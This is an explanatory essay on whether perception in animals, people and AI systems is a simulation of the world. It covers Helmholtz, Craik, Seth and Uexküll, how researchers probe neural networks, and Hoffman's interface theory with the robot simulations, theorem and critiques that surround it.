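# Do AI systems perceive a simulation of the world, and what would that mean for machine understanding?

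## What it means to call perception a simulation

Several theories in psychology, biology and neuroscience hold that people and animals experience a simplified model of their surroundings rather than the surroundings as they are. In these theories, the brain builds the model from limited sensory signals and leaves a great deal out. Writers often express this idea by calling perception a simulation. *The Evolutionary Argument Against Reality*, Quanta Magazine's 2016 interview with the cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, describes what we perceive in its introduction as the brain's best guess at the world, "a kind of internal simulation of an external reality".

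Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn images, text or game positions into long lists of numbers and compute their outputs from those numbers. The lists preserve some features of the input and lose others. Does such a system also perceive a simulation of the world, and would having one amount to understanding anything?

Whether AI systems perceive a simulation of the world depends a good deal on what "simulation" means. Strictly, a simulation is a model that is run to produce states representing the states of something else, as when a weather office runs a model of the atmosphere. People also use the term more loosely in three claims. The predictive claim is that an internal model produces perception by predicting sensory input. The interface claim is that perception shows the perceiver what is useful and hides most of the rest. The imitation claim is that a computer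 that reproduces the workings of a mental process has only imitated it. People who accept one of these claims often reject another.

### Perception as prediction

The predictive claim goes back to nineteenth-century physiology. In his 1878 lecture *The Facts of Perception*, Hermann von Helmholtz argued that sensations are "signs, not images" of their causes. An image has to resemble its object in some respect, as a statue shares the form of its sitter, whereas a sign only has to be the same whenever the same object appears under the same conditions. Helmholtz thought this consistency was enough for an important kind of knowledge. If a berry forms red pigment and sugar together as it ripens, we will sense red and sweet together. We can learn that regularity even though the redness and sweetness we feel belong to our nervous system and not to the berry.

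Helmholtz thought we interpret signs through what he called unconscious inferences. An ordinary inference applies a general rule to a particular case. In perception, the rule comes from many past impressions that we no longer remember individually, and the case is a new impression. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* reproduces a passage from 1868 in which he gives an example. If you touch a table with two fingers, with a grain of sand under each, you judge that there are two grains. If you press the fingers together with one grain between them, the same two nerves may carry the same sensations, but you judge that there is one grain because you are aware of where your fingers are. His rival Ewald Hering rejected this account, holding that spatial vision rests on an inborn disposition and that perception gives us direct access to real objects.

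The idea of a model that can run came later. In *The Nature of Explanation*, the psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) defined a model as a physical or chemical system with a "similar relation-structure to that of the process it imitates". A model need not look like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers, does not look like a tide, but it adds together oscillations of different frequencies so that its output rises and falls as the water does. Craik supposed that the nervous system works in a similar way, translating outside events into neural patterns, letting those patterns interact to produce new ones, and translating the result back into action. An organism that carries a "small-scale model" of the world and of its own possible actions can try out alternatives before choosing one. Craik also thought that any such model must break down somewhere, because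 it is an analogy and differs from its original.

Craik wrote about thought, so his work supports the predictive claim about perception only by extension. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine*, a later Cambridge thesis, builds a general theory of mental representation on Craik's ideas and connects it with recent neuroscience and machine learning.

The best-known current version comes from Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex. In *Being You* (2021), he describes perception as a "controlled hallucination", a phrase he first heard from the psychologist Chris Frith. In his account, the brain constantly predicts the causes of its sensory signals, uses the signals to detect errors in those predictions, and adjusts the predictions to reduce the errors. Seth's bolder claim is that we experience the content of the predictions and never the signals themselves. Many machines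 also predict their inputs and correct their errors, but we don't have to conclude from this that they experience their predictions.

Not everyone accepts this account even for people. In IAI's *Reality is not a controlled hallucination*, a critic calls it debatable nineteenth-century philosophy and argues that it undermines itself, because if reality is a hallucination, then so is the theory. That objection works against the slogan but has less force against Seth's own wording, in which a real coffee cup causes the signals that constrain the prediction.

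### Perception as an interface

In *A Foray into the Worlds of Animals and Humans*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll (1934) focused on what perception omits. He used the German word *Umwelt*, "environment", for the world that a particular animal can perceive and act on. Out of everything around it, the tick picks out butyric acid, a substance that mammals' skin gives off. The tick's Umwelt is "only a piece cut out of its surroundings". Human perception has gaps too. Two compass points a little over a centimetre apart feel distinct on the nape of the neck, but they seem to draw together and merge as an experimenter moves them down the back at the same spacing.

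But Uexküll added that the surroundings we use to judge how little the tick perceives are themselves only the human Umwelt, the world as humans perceive it. To say what a perceiver misses, someone has to describe what was there.

Hoffman makes a stronger claim than Helmholtz. In the Quanta Magazine interview, he compares perception to a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue, rectangular and in the lower right corner of the screen, but the file itself has none of these properties, and the icon is useful because it hides how the computer works. Hoffman argues that evolution has shaped human perception in the same way. Helmholtz could have agreed that the icon's blueness resembles nothing in the file. But he thought that regularities among our signs follow regularities among things, and Hoffman denies that natural selection favours even this correspondence.

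An encoding maps states of the world, or data about them, to a system's internal states. It is veridical if it preserves the structure of what it encodes, as the height of the mercury in a thermometer preserves the order of temperatures. An interface takes its shape from what is useful for action, and it may or may not preserve that structure.

### Imitation, and why the three claims are independent

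People often illustrate the imitation claim with weather. Seth's 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* points out that a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet and a simulated digestive system digests nothing, an argument the philosopher John Searle had earlier made against machine understanding. Seth makes an exception for processes that are themselves computations. Simulating one does bring it about, so a simulated pocket calculator really adds. The rainstorm example therefore cannot settle whether a machine perceives, because that depends on whether perception is more like rain or more like addition. Seth himself is writing about consciousness, and he argues against the computational view of it while granting that he might be wrong.

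Each claim can hold while the others fail. Suppose a brain predicted its inputs from a completely accurate model, and suppose that this kind of prediction is a computation. Then the predictive claim would be true, but perception would hide very little, and a machine running the same computation would really perceive. A creature that lets go of its twig whenever it smells butyric acid needs a detector and a reflex but no prediction, and its perceived world still contains almost nothing. If its perceiving consists only of a detector and a reflex, a machine with both would also be perceiving, not imitating perception. Finally, someone who shares Hering's view that we perceive real objects directly, without an intervening model, can still maintain that a computer only imitates perception.

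Writers combine these claims in different ways. Seth combines the predictive claim with the imitation claim, at least for consciousness. Uexküll thought that anyone who took living things for machines had no hope of glimpsing an Umwelt. So evidence for one claim is not evidence for another. If a network predicts its input well, that is evidence about whether it has a predictive model, but it doesn't show how much of the world the model hides or whether the network perceives.

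### What goes on inside a neural network

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce an output. The units usually form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The pattern of activity in a layer at a given moment is an internal state of the network.

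Training sets the network's weights to improve a score called the training objective, which usually depends only on the network's outputs. For a network that predicts text, the score might be the probability that the network assigned to the character that came next. The training program computes the score on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would improve it, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. Nobody specifies what information the internal states should carry, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

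Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, give a precise account of what they would be looking for, with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner as the example. The world *W* is a living room, and a camera α turns it into an image *X*. The network computes an internal state *Z* from the image by a function *f*₁, and motor commands *Y* from *Z* by a function *f*₂. Let *M* be a floor plan with the robot's position marked on it, and let φ be the procedure of drawing that plan from the room itself. The internal state contains a world model if there is a simple function *g* such that, for every state *w* of the room,

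*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*).

The plan read from the network should match the plan drawn from the room, though real networks meet this condition only approximately. "World model" here means a model of the environment's current state. In other work the phrase often means a model that predicts how the environment will change, an ability Li and colleagues deliberately leave out of their definition.

To look for *g*, researchers train a probe, a small model that reads a chosen variable off the network's internal activity. The probe has to be simple, because a powerful one could work out the floor plan by itself. Even then, a positive result may be trivial. Sometimes an equally simple probe could have read the variable straight from the input. For example, counts of which words occur near each other already contain rough directions for gender and for the link between a country and its capital,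 so finding these directions inside a language network may reflect the data more than anything the network has computed. The task can also force the result, as when a network trained to rate the sentiment of a text is found to encode sentiment.

A successful probe also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the probe found. Suppose one half of *Z* contains the floor plan, but the later layers read only the other half. The probe will recover the plan even though the plan has no effect on where the vacuum goes. So researchers also intervene by changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activity tracked the writer's sentiment. The network produced positive text when they held that unit at one and negative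 text when they held it at zero. Li and colleagues treat this as a model of one aspect of the world that causally affects one aspect of the output, but they note that a later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction.

Information is best called decodable if a probe can read it but nobody has shown that the network uses it. An internal representation is an internal state that carries information about something and is used by the system. Interventions on the network can distinguish the two, though failed interventions are harder to interpret than successful ones. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, several layers may read and rewrite the same information, so changing it at one layer may not be enough to affect the output.

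### Which distinctions survive

Compression means describing data with fewer bits, either exactly or with loss of detail. When detail is lost, something has to determine which detail. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) works through a case small enough to check by hand. The world has four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability one quarter. An agent has to name the first bit of the state, but it receives only the group that its encoding puts the state in.

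| State | Correct answer | Two-group encoding | Three-group encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | A | A |
| 01 | 0 | A | B |
| 10 | 1 | B | A |
| 11 | 1 | B | C |

It takes two bits to tell four equally likely states apart. The two-group encoding always narrows four possibilities to two, so it keeps one bit. Both states in each group share a first digit, and the agent is right every time.

The three-group encoding keeps more information. In states 01 and 11, which come up half the time, it identifies the state exactly and supplies two bits. The other half of the time, it leaves 00 and 10 as possibilities and supplies one bit. The average is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits, but only half a bit of that concerns the first digit. The agent must give a single answer for the merged group, which will be wrong for one of the two states, so the agent is right in three states out of four, or 75% of the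 time.

If the task is instead to name the second bit, the ranking reverses. The correct answer is the same for 00 and 10, so the three-group encoding allows a perfect score, while the two-group encoding does no better than chance. Neither encoding of this world is better in general, because its usefulness to the agent depends on which distinctions it keeps, and the number of bits is a poor guide to that.

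Having less information is not an advantage in itself. An agent that splits the group {10, 11} can still give the same answer for both states, so the split need not lower its score. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues checked all 135 comparisons in which one encoding adds distinctions to another and drops none. The finer encoding allowed a higher score in 90 of them and an equal score in 45. An encoding with less information can therefore score higher only if it keeps a distinction that the other loses, or if the score includes a penalty for information. With even a tiny penalty per bit, the two-group encoding scores higher than one that distinguishes all four states, because both identify the first bit perfectly.

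The example also shows that an agent can have information without using it. Suppose an agent distinguishes all four states but keeps naming the first bit after the task switches to the second. It would be right half the time, even though a probe of its internal state would find all the information the agent needs.

### Questions to ask of any system

For anything that might perceive or model its world, we can ask what its internal state keeps, what it loses, and what decided that. Evolution shaped the tick's encoding. In a neural network, the data and the training objective mostly determine the encoding, though the designers choose both.

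Interventions test whether the system uses the state. Craik had in mind the further ability to run the state forward. A vacuum that uses its floor plan to steer around a chair can compare routes in advance only if it can also compute where it would end up after a turn it has not made.

The state can be wrong in more than one way. Craik warned that a symbol is liable to mislead if it represents two distinct kinds of thing, as the merged group does with 00 and 10. A simpler error occurs if someone moves the sofa and the vacuum's floor plan still shows it by the window. Calling the plan wrong assumes that it is about the room, and a researcher's ability to read the plan off the machine does not establish that.

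## Foraging robots that evolved to see payoff instead of quantity

Hoffman's desktop comparison only illustrates his theory. His argument for it rests on simulations of evolution and a theorem. He developed the theory, called the interface theory of perception, with Manish Singh and Chetan Prakash, and they start by defining a perceptual strategy. Let *W* be the set of states the world can be in, and *X* the set of percepts, or perceptual experiences, that a creature can have. A perceptual strategy is a map *P* from *W* to *X* that gives the percept each state causes. If there is noise, *P* gives the probability of each percept in each state. Genes can influence the map, so natural selection can favour some maps over others.

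Hoffman, Singh and Prakash sort these maps by how much of the world's structure they preserve.

| Strategy | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Omniscient realist | The percepts are the world's states, all of them, with every relation intact |
| Naive realist | The percepts are some of the world's states, with their relations intact |
| Critical realist | The percepts need not be part of the world, but relations among them match relations in the world |
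| Hybrid realist | As for the critical realist, except that some percepts (shapes, say) do belong to the world while others (colours, say) do not |
| Strict interface | No percept belongs to the world, and relations among percepts match no relations in it |

Nobody defends omniscient realism, since we see only a narrow band of wavelengths and only the near surfaces of opaque objects. The dispute that matters is between critical realism and the strict interface view. In critical realism, percepts preserve the order of things in the world without being those things, as the column of a mercury thermometer preserves the order of temperatures without being a temperature. In a strict interface, percepts still depend on the world, or they would be useless, but their order doesn't match the order of anything in *W*.

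The payoff function, the rule that assigns a value to each state of the world for a given creature and task, determines which of the two does better. *The Interface Theory of Perception*, a later handbook chapter by Hoffman, gives the example of raw beef, which is worth a good deal as food to a hungry cheetah and nothing to a cow. If payoff rises with quantity, an encoding that preserves the order of quantities also preserves the order of payoffs. But many payoffs peak at an intermediate quantity. Too little salt kills an animal, for example, and so does too much. A creature with only a few percepts may then be unable to encode both the order of quantities and the order of payoffs.

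### Mark's robots

Justin Mark, working with Hoffman and Singh, tested whether simulated robots would evolve to see payoff or quantity. He adapted a genetic algorithm that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had written to evolve a can-collecting robot called Robby. A genetic algorithm is a program that searches for good solutions by imitating natural selection. *Does Evolution Favor True Perceptions?*, a 2013 conference paper by Hoffman, Singh and Mark, describes both Mitchell's version and Mark's.

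Robby moves around a walled ten-by-ten grid, where each square holds one soda can or none. It detects only the contents of its own square and the four next to it. Each of the five can be empty, hold a can or be a wall, so there are at most 3⁵ = 243 different situations. For each situation, one gene determines which of seven actions Robby takes: a step in one of four directions, a step in a random direction, staying put, or trying to pick up a can. Robby gains ten points for picking up a can, loses one for trying to pick up a can that isn't there, and loses five for walking into a wall.

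The program starts with 200 robots with random genes and gives each robot 100 grids to forage on, with 200 actions per grid. It then breeds a new generation, mostly from the high scorers, by splicing the genes of two parents and changing a few at random. The first robots bump into walls. After a thousand generations, the robots forage well, although they have no information about their position or any indication that their five readings come from a grid.

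In Mitchell's version only the actions evolve. Mark let the percepts evolve too. Each square now holds anything from 0 to 10 cans (the 2013 paper speaks of units of water, with the same numbers), and the payoff peaks in the middle:

| Cans | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The robot receives only a label, "red" or "green", instead of the number of cans. Eleven extra genes determine the label for each count from 0 to 10, which allows 2¹¹ = 2,048 colourings. After 500 generations the robots were again skilled foragers, and all of them had either red for 0, 1, 9 and 10 cans and green for 2 to 8, or the reverse. Hoffman and colleagues attribute the choice between these two colourings to chance, since nothing in the scoring favours red over green.

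Neither colouring ranks squares by how many cans they hold, so a square in the favoured colour may contain two cans or eight. To see why selection did not produce the more obvious division into low and high counts, suppose that every count is equally common and a robot must pick one of two squares by colour alone. Picking blindly would earn an average of 48/11, or about 4.36 points.

| Colouring | Average payoff of each colour | Average payoff from the better choice |
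|---|---|---|
| 0–5 against 6–10 | 4.83 and 3.80 | 4.62 |
| 0–2 against 3–10 | 1.33 and 5.50 | 5.19 |
| 0, 1, 9, 10 against 2–8 (evolved) | 0.50 and 6.57 | 5.77 |
| 0–2 and 8–10 against 3–7 | 1.33 and 8.00 | 6.02 |

Colouring squares by whether their count is low or high barely improves on picking at random. The small gain comes only from the count of 5, which has to go in one half or the other. Without it, both halves average exactly 3.8 points, so the colour carries no information about average payoff. The evolved colouring instead separates squares worth nearly nothing from the rest.

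The last row shows an even better result on this task, so the evolved colouring is not the best one for every purpose. This is probably because a robot with 200 actions and 100 squares has time to stop at squares worth three points, but would pass them by if its colouring grouped them with the worthless ones.

A second run penalized the robots for each direction they could see in, and let them turn around to look. As the penalty rose, they evolved to see in fewer directions. Together, the two runs show that an encoding that does not preserve the order of quantities can evolve from a random start and guide fairly complicated behaviour. They show this only for robots with two labels and one payoff function throughout their evolution.

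### The fitness-beats-truth theorem

A simulation's results depend on its settings, so Hoffman's group also looked for a general proof. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, by Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, presents one. The paper circulated in 2017 and was published in 2021. It compares two creatures that receive the same percepts but choose between those percepts differently.

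The "Truth" creature works out which state of the world most probably caused each percept, then takes the option whose state has the highest payoff. The "Fitness-only" creature averages the payoffs of all the states that could have caused each percept, weighted by their probability, and takes the option with the highest average.

Prakash and colleagues give an example with three foods and two sensory signals, which we can call A and B.

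| Food | How common | Chance of causing A | Chance of causing B | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 20 |
| Second | 3/7 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Third | 3/7 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 3 |

Given signal A, the probabilities of the three foods are 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13, so the second food, worth 4, is the most likely. Given B, they are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the third food, worth 3, is the most likely. The Truth creature compares only these two values and takes A. But the average payoff of A is (20 + 36 + 9)/13 = 5, while that of B is (20 + 4 + 9)/5 = 6.6, so the Fitness-only creature takes B. It will usually get the worst food, but its one-in-five chance of getting the best, worth 20, more than makes up for that.

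According to the theorem, if there are *n* possible percepts, Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth, meaning it eventually drives Truth to extinction, with probability at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1) across all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities. With four percepts the bound is one third, and with a hundred it is about 98%. Both creatures know the payoff function, the prior probabilities and the map from world to percepts. They take turns choosing territories in a large population. The payoffs may change over time, so long as both creatures always know the current ones.

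Part of this is true by definition, since a rule that picks the highest average payoff cannot have a lower average than another rule choosing from the same options. The substantial claim is about how often the two rules differ, and its proof is open to question. Prakash and colleagues count *n* ways for the creatures to favour the same territory and compare that with *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of territories, as though every pairing were equally likely. But if each percept had only one possible cause, the most probable state would be the only possible one, and the two creatures would always agree, no matter how many percepts they had. The advantage of Fitness-only comes from ambiguity in the percepts, and the bound does not depend on how much ambiguity there is.

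The shared percepts also limit what the theorem shows about perception. Truth loses because it discards every possibility except the most probable one before comparing payoffs, while Fitness-only keeps them all, with their probabilities. If anything, Fitness-only uses more of the information about the world. A creature that built a detailed model of its surroundings, kept track of its uncertainty and then chose by average payoff would count as Fitness-only here.

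The abstract published in 2021 states that if perception involves inference to states of the objective world, then a strategy that seeks only payoff does better. Prakash and colleagues take this as a reason to give up the assumption that perception involves inference to such states. In their view, perception does involve inference, but only among the creature's own representations.

### Whether the realists had a fair chance

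Several critics think that Hoffman's group chose weak opponents. The psychologist John Hummel argues this in the Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* He discusses an earlier game in which a resource varies from 0 to 100, payoffs peak at 50, and each player sees four colours. The realist's colours change at 25, 50 and 75, so two of them meet at the peak, and the realist cannot tell the best quantities from mediocre ones on the same side. The interface player has a colour that covers both sides of the peak. Hummel points out that if the realist's colours moved half a band to the right, one of them would too.

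In *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that four equal bands give the most accurate estimate of the quantity. Moving the bands would make the percepts more useful but less accurate, as the theory predicts. That is a fair point about accuracy. However, their own definition of a critical realist requires only that the map preserve structure, and the shifted bands still run from less to more. The player Hummel describes is therefore a realist by that definition.

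The robots offer a cleaner test of this objection. With two colours, an order-preserving colouring needs a single boundary, and the second row of the table above shows the best place for it. Moving the boundary there raises the average score from 4.62 to 5.19, still short of the evolved colouring's 5.77, because one boundary cannot separate the middle from both ends. A robot that saw 0–2, 3–7 and 8–10 cans as three colours in order, and had learned to prefer the middle one, would score 6.02, as much as the best two-colour scheme in the table, and would also know which squares held more. In this world, keeping the order takes one extra colour. Whether selection would favour the extra colour depends on the resources it takes and on whether the robot ever has a use for the order.

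Hummel's deeper objection is that the simulations fail to separate perception from behaviour. Most animals can learn to respond differently to the same percept. Suppose the best quantity is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. An animal whose percepts rank quantities can learn to choose a higher one. The interface animal cannot, because 75 and 25 look alike to it. Singh, Prakash and Hoffman reply that the robots had separate genes for percepts and actions, both of which evolved, and that no realist colouring appeared in the last generation. They add that an interface need not, in principle, adapt more slowly than a realist encoding.

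The first reply is correct about the robots. The second needs a distinction between adapting over generations and adapting within a lifetime. Over generations, selection could produce a new colouring. But suppose the rules changed during a robot's life so that every can was worth one point. Squares coloured for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans hold five on average, and so do squares coloured for 2 to 8. Nothing the robot learned about its two colours would help it find fuller squares, because each colour covers both low and high counts. Angelucci and colleagues, in *Does Evolution Favor Accurate Perception*, add environmental change to Hoffman's model and find that partly accurate perceivers then do better.

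Barton Anderson, one of the commentators listed in the Psychonomic Society's overview, *The Interface Theory of Perception*, uses Hoffman's favourite example to argue against him. Hoffman argues that bodies need a moderate amount of salt, so its payoff peaks in the middle, and that perception should follow the payoff. Anderson replies that an animal trying to stay in balance has to know which way it is out of balance. If too little salt and too much salt produce the same percept, the animal can tell that something is wrong but not whether to look for salt or avoid it. The animal's preference should peak in the middle, while its percept of saltiness should keep rising with the amount of salt.

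This seems right for any creature that can correct an imbalance. Mark's robots never face the problem because they can only take a square's contents or leave them, and cannot add cans to a square that has too few. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, replying to another commentator, Gary Lupyan, deny that an interface has to be inflexible. An organism may have several representations, each serving a different group of payoffs. What happens when one representation must serve many goals is a separate question.

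In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez rebuilt the model with a sender that observes a quantity between 0 and 1 and passes one of four signals to a receiver, which uses the signals to choose among resources. When a resource's value equals the quantity, the best encoding preserves order and earns 0.736 on average. When the value peaks in the middle, the best order-preserving encoding earns 0.479 and the best interface earns 0.675, so Hoffman's result reappears. Some of the gap comes from the receiver, which always prefers the highest-ranked signal. An order-preserving sender has to use that signal for the peak and for everything above it, so the receiver picks overripe black bananas over yellow ones. A receiver that could learn to prefer a middle signal would avoid this mistake.

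But Martínez focuses mainly on the agent's reliance on a single cue. That cue contains everything needed to work out what is useful, so the sender can do the calculation and pass on the answer. Animals usually have to combine several senses with memory. Martínez describes a second model, inspired by bark beetles, in which the agent has two possible responses and each is best in a different context. The sender does not know the context, so it cannot work out which response would be more useful. The encoding with the highest payoff reports the quantity and leaves the decision to a later stage. In these conditions, selection for usefulness alone produces an encoding that tracks the world.

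Worden (2024), writing about bees and bats in *Three-Dimensional Spatial Cognition*, argues that fitness beats truth only for animals with very few choices of action. A flying bee uses its sense of where things are for almost everything it does, and any error may be fatal, so he expects selection to have made its model of nearby space about as accurate as its senses allow. He supports this with a program that computes the best possible model from given sense data. It doesn't simulate evolution, so it shows what an accurate model would require but not whether bees have one.

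### What it takes for a percept to be true

In *Perceptual representation, veridicality, and the interface theory of perception* (2015), the philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects to the contest's definition of true perception, which depends on whether percepts are part of the world. A map can correctly show that a river lies east of some mountains without containing a river. Cohen says that to find out whether a percept is true, we have to know its content, meaning how it represents the world, and then check whether the world is that way.

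This matters for Hoffman and his colleagues' animal examples. Dragonflies find water to lay their eggs in by looking for horizontally polarised light, so they sometimes lay them on shiny tombstones. Male jewel beetles try to mate with beer bottles that are brown, glossy and dimpled like a female's wing cases. The dragonfly's percept is false at the tombstone if it means "water here", but true if it means "horizontally polarised light here", in which case the dragonfly has merely responded in a way that usually works. Cohen thinks evolutionary history cannot determine which reading is right, because selecting for one was as good as selecting for the other while polarised light and water went together. Even the desktop icon may be accurate. It would be false if it meant that the computer contained something blue and rectangular, but users take it to mean that a file is stored under a certain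 label, which is true.

Cohen also argues that Hoffman's own theory is committed to true perception, because if percepts are tuned to payoffs, they represent payoffs and may do so correctly. Hoffman rejects this. In a rejoinder posted in Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* (2019), he writes that percepts are "satisficing solutions", meaning good enough ones, to the problem of getting more fitness points than one's competitors. In the joint reply with Singh and Prakash, he likewise says that a creature's percepts need only be slightly better tuned to fitness than its rivals'.

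That may well be true of animals, but it does not apply to the robots, whose colouring follows payoff exactly. Every square in the favoured colour is worth at least three points, and every other square is worth at most one. The evolved colouring therefore preserves the order of payoffs, although it loses the order of counts. What a square is worth to a robot is also a fact about that square and that robot. Calling an encoding "veridical" therefore requires specifying which structure it preserves. The colouring alone does not determine whether a colour is *about* the number of cans or their value.

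### Space-time as an interface

So far the argument has been about encodings of quantities, but Hoffman draws a much larger conclusion, that space and time themselves belong to our interface. In his handbook chapter, he describes space-time as our species' desktop and physical objects as its icons. He thinks something exists when we look away, but it is not a snake or a cliff and doesn't resemble one. He argues that we should still take our percepts seriously, just as we are careful about dragging a green icon to the trash even though the file itself isn't green.

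Hoffman says the theory can be tested, and with Singh and Prakash he lists four predictions. The first is that physicists will find that space-time emerges from something more fundamental. The second is that no physical object has a definite position, momentum or spin while nobody observes it, and Hoffman cites experiments in quantum physics to support this. The third is that physical objects have no causal powers, and the fourth is a special case of the third, that neurons cause none of our behaviour or experiences. But physicists could confirm the first prediction without learning anything about natural selection, so confirming it would be weak evidence for a theory of perception.

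Hoffman uses another result, the Invention of Symmetry Theorem, to argue that we could land a spacecraft on Mars even if space were only an interface. He takes the theorem to mean that an observer could perceive three-dimensional space, and act in it with perfectly predictable results, even if the world had no such structure. He says the observer's success would imply only that the world has enough states.

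Under the theorem, many different states of the world may cause the same percept, and those states can differ in any way. But acting on the world and then perceiving it must give the same result as applying the corresponding change to the percept directly. So if we group the states of the world by the percept they cause, the observer's actions must change one group into another in the same pattern as they change the percepts. That is already a correspondence between perception and the world, and it is close to what Helmholtz had in mind when he said that regularities among our signs follow regularities among things.

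The robot results fall far short of supporting these claims. Mark's simulation supports the more modest claim that selection can favour an encoding that ignores some of the world's structure, when payoffs do not follow that structure and the creature has few percepts and little need to change its behaviour. The critics mostly accept this. Hummel says he has taught for 25 years that our needs shape what we see.

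The metaphysical result would require a much stronger argument, showing that selection removes every correspondence with the world for creatures as flexible as we are, and that the concepts of space and object therefore fail to apply to the world. Anderson and Martínez each describe ordinary conditions in which selection would favour keeping the order of quantities, which counts against the first step. The theorem doesn't cover the second step, since its two creatures share one map and one list of world states.

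### Whether the theory undermines its own evidence

Hummel objects that if the interface theory is true, our percepts of rulers and instruments are as unreliable as all the others, so we could never find out that it was true. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash reply that no scientific theory can be proved true, because different theories can always fit the same data. This answers the familiar, weaker complaint that data never quite settle a question, but Hummel's complaint is that the interface theory gives us reason to distrust the data.

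Allan (2022), in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, states the difficulty as three claims that he thinks cannot all be true: (1) what we perceive supports the theory that perception evolved by natural selection, (2) perception did evolve that way, and (3) natural selection generally eliminates true perceptions. Hoffman needs the first two claims to argue for the third, but the third seems to undermine the first.

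Allan examines three answers from Hoffman. In 2014 Hoffman and Prakash said there was no contradiction, because the claim about perception is a scientific hypothesis that makes testable predictions. Allan objects that this is irrelevant to whether the evidence for evolution survives. In 2015 Hoffman, Singh and Prakash said that their results apply to perception and not to other faculties. Selection might favour accurate arithmetic, for instance, because a creature benefits from being able to tell that two apples are worth about twice as much as one. Allan accepts the point about arithmetic but says it doesn't help, because the simulations are about organisms and resources, which we know about through perception.

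The third and most interesting answer, in Hoffman's chapter, is that evolutionary theory has an abstract core, sometimes called universal Darwinism, that consists only of variation, selection and retention. The theorem uses this core and doesn't mention DNA or animals, so in his view we can now discard the biology that led us to it. Hoffman accepts that on this view DNA does not exist when nobody perceives it. Allan replies that this leaves nothing for evolution to happen to.

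Hoffman can answer that reply by saying that selection acts on whatever really exists. The mathematics would still hold, because the theorem allows *W* to be almost any set of states. But he would lack a reason to think that whatever really exists varies, reproduces and competes for payoffs. Our evidence that anything does this comes from fossils, beetles and breeding experiments, which are icons according to his theory.

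Allan's three claims may not be strictly contradictory, since a percept can be evidence without resembling its cause. An icon vanishing from the desktop is good evidence that someone has deleted a file. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash argue similarly, in defence of science, that a researcher can propose both a structure for the world and a map from the world to our percepts, then work out what we should observe. But an icon is evidence about a file only if changes in icons correspond reliably to changes in files. The more of this correspondence Hoffman allows, the more of the world's structure our percepts preserve, which weakens the claim that they preserve none.

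The modest result avoids the difficulty because whoever runs the simulation can count the cans and compare the counts with the colours. Hoffman and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to the 2013 paper that they treat water, salt and food as objective only for the sake of example. They say that if human percepts are a strict interface, these things are symbols too.

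## Agents that must serve many goals with one way of seeing

Mark's robots had a single score to maximise, and their colours evolved to follow it, but most animals want different things at different times. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a frog that lays its eggs in brackish pools and eats fly larvae that live mostly in fresh ones. The eggs fail in water that is too fresh or too salty, so a frog looking for a place to lay could do well with one percept for both extremes. When the same frog was hungry, it could not use that percept to tell the fresh pools from the very salty ones.

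In 2012, Hoffman and Singh asked whether perception becomes more accurate when it must serve more payoff functions. They saw no principled reason why it should, but left the question open pending detailed models. Berke and colleagues later built a simulation, and a general theory followed in 2026.

### One colouring for many payoff functions

The simulated world contains 11 resources, numbered from 1 to 11 in order of quantity, and an agent sees each one as red or green. That gives 2,048 possible colourings, the same number as for Mark's robots. Berke and colleagues count a colouring as veridical if it preserves order. With two colours, this means that a single boundary separates the red quantities from the green ones, which is true of only about 1% of colourings.

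Each run starts with 1,000 agents with random colourings, which play 100 rounds per generation. In each round, an agent picks one of 2 to 11 resources. The program draws the round's payoff function from a fixed set, and the agent knows which function applies. The agent works out which colour is worth more on average under that function and takes a resource of that colour. Its colouring stays the same whatever the payoff function. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each of an offspring's 11 inherited colours has a one in a thousand chance of flipping.

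Berke and colleagues excluded payoff functions that only rise or only fall with quantity, because an interface tuned to such a function would preserve order anyway. They varied the number of functions in the set and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each number, with 1,500 generations per run.

| Payoff functions in the set | Runs that ended with a veridical colouring as the commonest |
|---|---|
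| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

With one payoff function, 92% of runs ended with a non-veridical colouring, which largely repeats the earlier result. In the other 8%, the payoff was often higher at one end of the range, so a single boundary happened to separate good quantities from bad. With 2,000 functions, 82% of all agents divided the quantities almost evenly, into groups of five and six.

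An agent with only two colours must use each for several quantities, and it loses least by grouping quantities that are worth about the same. Under one payoff function, 2 and 10 may have equal value. Under many functions with peaks in different places, only neighbouring quantities reliably have similar values, so the best groups are blocks of neighbours. This depends on payoffs changing smoothly with quantity. Berke and colleagues accept that if payoffs varied randomly from one quantity to the next, selection would favour no colouring over any other.

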